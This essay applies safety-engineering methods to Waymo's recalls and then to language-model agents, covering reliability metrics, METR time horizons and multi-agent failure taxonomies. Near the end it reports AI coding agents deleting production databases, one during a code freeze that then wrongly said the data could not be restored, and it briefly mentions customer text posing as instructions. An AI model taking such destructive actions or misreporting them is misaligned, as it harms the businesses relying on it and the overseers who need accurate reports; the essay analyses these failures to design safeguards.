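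Rivers reports that the new recall covers 4,488 vehicles that use the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. Waymo has no final remedy yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. *The Straits Times' Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports Waymo's statement that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo filed a second recall the same day, after a car following a police officer's directions had a collision when something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had finished correcting that defect on 6 November.

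### Does the growth model fit?

Fitting the model requires the number of freeway miles driven, which Waymo's recall reports do not give. The reports list 13 events before the restriction in May, and Rivers gives 11 after the return in June, for a total of 24. If Waymo drove as many freeway miles in the second period as in the first, the total mileage doubled, and β = ln(24/13)/ln 2 ≈ 0.9. Other assumptions about mileage give quite different values of β.

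| Freeway miles in the second period, compared with the first | Estimated β | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 1.5 | Events become more frequent |
| Equal | 0.9 | Almost no improvement |
| Twice as many | 0.6 | Clear improvement |
| Four times as many | 0.4 | Strong improvement |

The second period was shorter, at about four and a half months instead of six, but the fleet was growing, and Waymo had extended freeway service to Miami in May and Austin in September. The two middle rows are both plausible, and they support very different conclusions about the June remedy.

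Better mileage figures would not make the model fit well. The 13 events fell on only three dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so seven cars in one evening may have repeated a single failure. The new cities and new software also break the assumption of stable conditions. The two sets of events may not be fully comparable, since the first recall concerned construction zones and the second concerns closed lanes in general.

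A quiet period is weak evidence that a correction worked. Rivers lists no events in the 98 days between the return to freeways on 25 June and 1 October, and then 11 in 40 days. Someone who judged the correction in September might have called it a success.

### The inquiry into the school-bus remedy

The same question arose about Waymo's earlier recall over cars passing stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem. Waymo had reported that every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November 2025, but NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after that date. It will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 and quotes Waymo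 as saying it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

Even if most incidents came after the correction, that doesn't prove the correction failed. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 13 school weeks before it and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it. Then 60 percent of the incidents came after the correction, but the weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.8. If there were also more cars on the road, the rate per mile would have fallen even further. NHTSA's public summary gives no totals, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

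Early evidence from Austin was discouraging. The Austin school district reported 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, in a letter that NHTSA published. Five came after 5 November 2025, when Waymo assured the district that software updates had resolved the issue. The letter dates from the same month, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. At 1.5 a week, the rest of November would have brought about five violations, so the count shows no improvement. However, Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, and some of the five cars may not have had it.

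Later incidents can also have other causes. On 12 January 2026, for example, a remote agent wrongly sent a stopped car past a school bus, which the software correction could not have prevented. If most of the later incidents turn out to have new causes, the correction may have fixed the original defect as Waymo intended, but the hazard would remain because the cars would still be passing school buses.

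Philip Koopman is less patient in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, where he counts two failed fixes and asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company says a problem is solved. He also notes that only 2 percent of the human drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again. A fine teaches a human driver directly, but it has no effect on a driverless car until engineers find the cause. Once they do, a good correction can reach the whole fleet within days, which is the main advantage of software and a reason to expect more from it.

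### A good average with a recurring failure

Rivers reports that Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In December 2025, according to BGR, the company claimed 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80 percent fewer with any injury. Waymo divides its crashes by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, then compares that rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. That estimate has to account for differences in roads and for minor crashes that nobody reports to the police. Serious crashes are easier to compare because the police usually record them.

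Other evidence supports this. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles and found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Claims are a useful second source, but Waymo's own researchers took part in the study, and it predates the public freeway service. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars. The newspaper's analysis is more independent than the other two, but a falling crash rate doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers.

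A fleet can have a good average and still fail repeatedly in one situation. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles, and driverless cars have one over the same distance. The driverless cars also illegally pass 100 of the 10,000 stopped school buses they meet, ten times as many as human drivers would. If one illegal pass in 1,000 seriously injures a child, the 100 passes add 0.1 expected serious crashes, and the reduction in serious crashes falls only from 95 to 94.5 percent. All these figures are invented except the factor of ten, which is Koopman's rough estimate of how much worse Waymo's record is than human drivers' around school buses.

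The overall figure is also less certain than it looks when it is based on few crashes. With one crash where human drivers would have had 20, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 72 to 99.9 percent. Even a 72 percent reduction would be a large improvement, but results could still be much worse on some roads or with some software versions.

Koopman raises another problem with relying on past miles. If the cars had always passed school buses, Waymo either didn't know or didn't act. If they began doing so in autumn 2025, the good record came from earlier software and did not predict how the new version would behave. Waymo's explanation of the recalled defect supports the second possibility. An average over many releases is good evidence of the company's general ability to build a safe driver, but weaker evidence of how safe its latest release is.

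If the only choice is between the service as it is and no service, there is a strong argument for accepting a few bad situations in exchange for far fewer injuries overall. Koopman describes two other options. He says the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, which Waymo refused to do, and he suggests that the cars could use bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Suspending the service for several hours a day might put more passengers in cars with human drivers, who crash more often and also pass school buses. Routing the cars away from buses would avoid most of that added risk.

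### What the public reports leave out

Federal reporting concentrates on crashes. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, suffered minor injuries. Crash statistics do not include near misses, such as a car driving through a construction zone and forcing a worker to jump aside. They would also omit an event in Austin, where one car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Dietterich wants organisations to count near misses like these.

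Regulators may therefore depend on chance observers. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the first school-bus inquiry, lists media reports as the prompt. Koopman points out that most known cases are from Austin because its buses carry cameras, while detection in Atlanta depends on someone seeing the car. More reports from Austin therefore don't show that the cars behave worse there. Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is only modest evidence of improvement, because a citation requires a witness or a camera as well as a violation, and the period includes the summer holidays.

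Regulators sometimes don't publish all the failure data they have. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, reports that NHTSA's document for the new inquiry marks the total number of incidents as confidential. NHTSA does withhold such numbers elsewhere. Its summary of an October inquiry into a Ford recall refers to "a redacted number" of failures that Ford had reported.

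The most important missing figure is exposure, meaning how often the cars faced the situation in which they failed. Dividing the 11 closed-lane events by total trips gives an almost meaningless rate, because most trips go nowhere near a closed freeway lane. Waymo told CBS News that it serves over half a million trips a week on surface streets, which would make that rate about one in 260,000. Engineers would need to know how many closures the cars met with each software release and how many they entered. Waymo could not get those numbers from the cars' logs alone, since a car that fails to recognise a construction zone also fails to record that it met one. The company would have to compare the routes its cars drove with road agencies' lists of closures.

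## Do these methods work for language models and agents built into software?

Waymo's cars only have to drive, and its engineers can at least compare their routes with a list of road closures. Many businesses now give language models jobs whose limits are much harder to define. An agent is a system in which a language model can use tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and software runs the model in a loop until it has finished a task. Suppose a car rental company has an agent that answers customers' messages and can look up bookings, change them and issue refunds.

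### What changes when a model can use tools

Engineers could state the pedestrian detector's function in measurable terms, but the rental agent has to deal with whatever customers write, within company policy. A customer might dispute a cleaning charge, extend a booking and ask whether the car may go on a ferry, all in one message. Several different replies could be acceptable, so testers can't just compare the output with a single correct answer.

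The agent also has no operational design domain (ODD) in the usual sense, because a customer can type anything. But engineers can limit the agent's actions, so the closest equivalent to an ODD is its list of tools and permissions. A strange message can do little damage if the agent can only search, and much more if it can delete records.

A language model can also produce different outputs from the same input. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, and the software usually picks each one at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that results vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because servers round numbers differently depending on how busy they are. This rarely affects a detector's output, but in a language model it can change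 a word when two candidates are almost equally likely, and every later word depends on that one. An agent therefore has a probability of success on each task, unlike the detector, which was either right or wrong about each image.

Finally, the rental company probably doesn't train the model but pays a supplier for access, and the supplier may update or withdraw the model. After an update, test results for the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one, as with a retrained detector, but here the company may not know what changed. It can ask for a fixed version while the supplier still offers one, and repeat its tests before switching. By the 3/n rule, it needs 3,000 conversations without a failure for each version to claim that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong.

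### Which methods carry over

STPA suits an agent better than a detector because an agent issues commands, which makes it a controller. Its process model consists of the conversation and the results its tools have returned. All four kinds of unsafe control action apply to a refund. The agent may fail to issue a refund that the company owes, issue one that it doesn't owe, issue one before checking the customer's identity, or keep issuing them. It might do the last if the payment system responds slowly and the agent tries again. Engineers can prevent this by making the payment system reject a second refund for the same charge, and they don't need to know anything about the model to do so.

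FMEA also works if the team goes through the tools one by one. "Wrong amount" and "wrong customer" are useful failure modes for the refund tool, and their effects are easy to trace. The occurrence rating is as hard to justify as it was for the detector, and a new model version can suddenly change it.

The operational profile is easier to obtain for these systems than for a car, since the company can sample its own customers' messages. But the failure rate is less informative. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If 99 failures in 100 cost $10 and the other costs $100,000, the average is about $1,010. A test that produced 50 failures would have a 61 percent chance of including none of the expensive ones, in which case the measured average would be $10.

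Runtime assurance probably needs the least change. A conventional program can check every tool call before carrying it out. For example, it could send any refund above $200 to an employee. A second language model could also check the first, although it may well make the same mistakes.

### Errors over many steps

An agent may need dozens of steps to complete one task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, the agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it completes 20 steps 82 percent of the time and 100 steps 37 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

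Agents can repair some of their errors. When a program fails to run, it returns an error message, and the agent can correct the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, attributes the growing length of the tasks that agents complete partly to a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an agent makes errors in 1 percent of steps and repairs nine out of ten of them, its effective error rate falls to 0.1 percent per step, and it completes 100 steps about 90 percent of the time. But an agent can repair only the errors that it notices and can undo, and it may not notice that it has refunded the wrong customer, because the mistake produces no error message.

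Errors also tend to occur together, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the error rate per step is 0.1 percent on nine tasks in ten and 9.1 percent on the tenth. The average is still 1 percent, but the agent completes 81 percent of 100-step tasks, compared with 37 percent if the rate were 1 percent on every task. It almost never completes the hard ones, even with repeated attempts. An early mistake can also make later checks useless. If the agent opens the wrong customer's file, everything it reads afterwards will be consistent with that file.

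### Consistency over repeated runs

Average success doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Researchers use two measures to tell them apart. If a task's success probability is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ,

averaged over all tasks. The first is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second is the chance that all of them do. Rabanser and colleagues add a third measure, outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)². It is 1 when every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every result is a coin flip.

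Two imaginary agents, each with an average success rate of 80 percent, get very different scores.

| Agent | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes 80 tasks in 100, never the other 20 | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Completes any task 80% of the time | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |

The second agent is more useful for writing code, if a test can reject bad attempts before anyone uses them. The first agent is easier to manage for refunds, where the first attempt is final, because the company can find out which 20 kinds of request it fails on and have employees handle those.

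Outcome consistency has to be read together with accuracy, since an agent that fails every task also scores 1. The score is also too high when testers run each task only a few times. With five runs per task, an agent with a random 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

### Reliability measured separately from accuracy

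Rabanser and colleagues used twelve such measures to test 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They grouped the measures into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. They tested the models on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, which is close to the rental agent's job. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used the other 26. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model supported it.

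They found that accuracy rose considerably over those two years while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models often matched or exceeded larger ones. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in different orders.

The overall score may understate progress. It averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left little room to improve. One of those two was how well agents coped with broken tools, which the researchers simulated by making a fifth of calls fail. Agents had more trouble with reworded instructions. For example, a rental agent might handle a database time-out but fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

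Confidence matched average success rate more closely in recent models than in older ones. This doesn't necessarily help a company decide which cases to give to a person. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence every time and succeeds 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which fifth of its answers are wrong. Recent models were generally better than older ones at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones on τ-bench, but not on GAIA.

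On τ-bench, the most frequent safety violation was a wrong charge or refund. Severe violations were rare, but a language model did the judging, and 26 tasks are far too few to estimate how often a rare event happens. The experiment used only one software set-up per set of tasks, and a different set-up might have given different results.

An agent needs to be more consistent when nobody reviews its output before it is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

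### Task length at 50 and 80 percent success

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that neither horizon is how long an agent can work unattended.

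The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's 2025 report gave 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the 80 percent horizon is about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Its 50 percent horizon is at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

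If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of a task, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. For GPT-5, it was less than a fifth. GPT-5 failed some short tasks and completed some long ones, so its success rate declined more gradually with task length than the simple step calculation predicts. Giving an agent shorter tasks helps, but less than that calculation suggests.

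METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a horizon of about half a minute, only a rough indication of how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

METR's data also show that failures on repeated runs aren't independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it completed the mixed ones half the time, its chance of succeeding six times in a row on a randomly chosen task would be about 34 percent. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, that figure would be under 2 percent. Repeated runs of one task therefore don't count as separate trials under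 the 3/n rule.

The horizon estimates are imprecise. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction reduced the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. An 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes is within that range, so a small change in the success rate could move it a long way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but finds the rate at which horizons double to be much more certain.

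METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Nearly all involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answer. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly on tasks that a program can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

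Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied by task, from 79 percent for monitoring a model's training to 25 percent for writing code to run one. Naam calculates an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes from the OpenAI data and about 9 minutes from similar Google data.

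Naam compares the OpenAI figure with a METR horizon extrapolated to current models and finds a 33-fold gap. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task. An expert who knew the project might need only a tenth as long, which would leave a gap of about threefold. Naam's figure for OpenAI also includes his own correction for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Other evidence suggests that good benchmark results don't carry over fully to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

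### Failures in systems with several agents

Some designers divide a task among several agents, such as one that plans, one that writes code and one that checks it. Cemri and colleagues examined how such systems fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). In an early version of this work, expert annotators studied five open-source systems on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces (records of complete runs) from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026).

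Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure modes in three categories. The first covers the system's design and specification, such as an agent ignoring its instructions. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's message. The third covers checking the result and deciding when to stop.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives frequencies for 13 of the 14 failure modes, which it describes as coming from its own agents. The most frequent were repeating a step without progress (15.7 percent), acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2 percent) and disobeying the task specification (11.8 percent). Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks made up another 17.3 percent. The category called misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3 percent, but almost two thirds of that was agents drifting from the task or contradicting their own reasoning,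 which an agent can do alone. Ignoring another agent or withholding information from it came to only 2.7 percent.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair the designs by defining the agents' roles more precisely and changing how the agents were coordinated, but these changes were not enough to solve the problem. They conclude that better models won't be enough either, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. The comparison is plausible, but their conclusion is a prediction about models that didn't exist when they collected their traces. Frequent errors such as repeated steps could well become rarer as individual models improve.

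The 14 modes are a useful checklist for the first column of an FMEA, but they don't help much with the occurrence rating. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an engineer can't tell from a system's design which modes it is most likely to show. The paper also cites a finding that a single agent with the same tools and information often does as well as several, at much lower cost. A team should therefore try a single agent first, since this removes the interfaces between agents and the failures that go with them.

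### Microsoft's failure mode analysis

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, produced the *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025. The abstract describes the work as a failure mode and effects analysis. The team consulted people across the company and analysed existing agents and ones it expected in the future. It found new failure modes that occur only in agentic systems, especially those with several agents, and listed them alongside many others.

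The taxonomy covers both safety and security. The car standard ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, but safety and security are hard to separate for an agent because a customer's message reaches the model as text, just as the company's instructions do. An agent might issue an unjustified refund because it misunderstood an honest customer or because a dishonest one wrote something that looked like an instruction. A spending limit in the payment system would limit the loss in both cases.

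Cemri and colleagues derived their categories from recorded failures, whereas Microsoft's team also had to imagine failures of systems nobody had yet built. An FMEA is meant to anticipate such failures, but including them makes the list harder to verify. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes how Microsoft's team revised the list in June 2026 after spending a year attacking agents. A company that uses the taxonomy still has to judge how serious each failure would be in its own system. "Wrong permissions" is a far more serious problem for an agent that can delete the bookings database than for one that can only read opening hours.

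### The PocketOS deletion

In late April 2026, the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depend on. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent sent Railway, the company's cloud provider, a single command that removed the database and all the backups stored at the same level. This took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

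Crane blames systemic failures at both suppliers. PocketOS also contributed by running the agent with access to live systems instead of in a test environment, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* points out.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced what he calls a confession, which listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence for a root-cause analysis because a language model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not reflect what led to the command. The record of commands and permissions is more reliable and is enough to identify the missing safeguards.

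A fault tree would have exposed the weakest point. The data is permanently lost only if the database is deleted AND the backup is unusable. Suppose the database is accidentally deleted once in 1,000 days, and the backup is unusable one time in 100. If these events are independent, the company loses its data once in 100,000 days. But here one command deleted both, making it a common cause of the two failures. The backup doesn't protect against this kind of accident, so the company loses its data once in 1,000 days.

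Some of the data apparently survived elsewhere. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a less established source, reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but that full reconstruction would take weeks.

A similar accident had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but the customer, Jason Lemkin, recovered it by hand. Replit's chief executive announced that the company had automatically separated development databases from production ones, improved its system for restoring data, and begun work on a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to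 Fortune (2025).

None of Replit's changes depends on the model becoming more reliable. The code freeze was an instruction, and an agent that follows 99.9 percent of its instructions will still break one in 1,000. If the agent has no permission to delete a production database, the same error results only in a refused command. The changes protected only Replit's own customers, not PocketOS, which used other suppliers.

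An analyst using STPA would treat "delete" as a control action and identify when it is unsafe, which is whenever the target contains live data. The cloud provider could then require a person's approval in that case, or keep deleted data for a week before erasing them. Approvals slow the work down, and stored data take up space. Requiring approval for every command would be worse, because people soon click through requests that are nearly always harmless. If an agent sends 200 commands a day and only one of them deletes anything, a person who has to approve just that one is much more likely to read it than a person who has to approve all 200.
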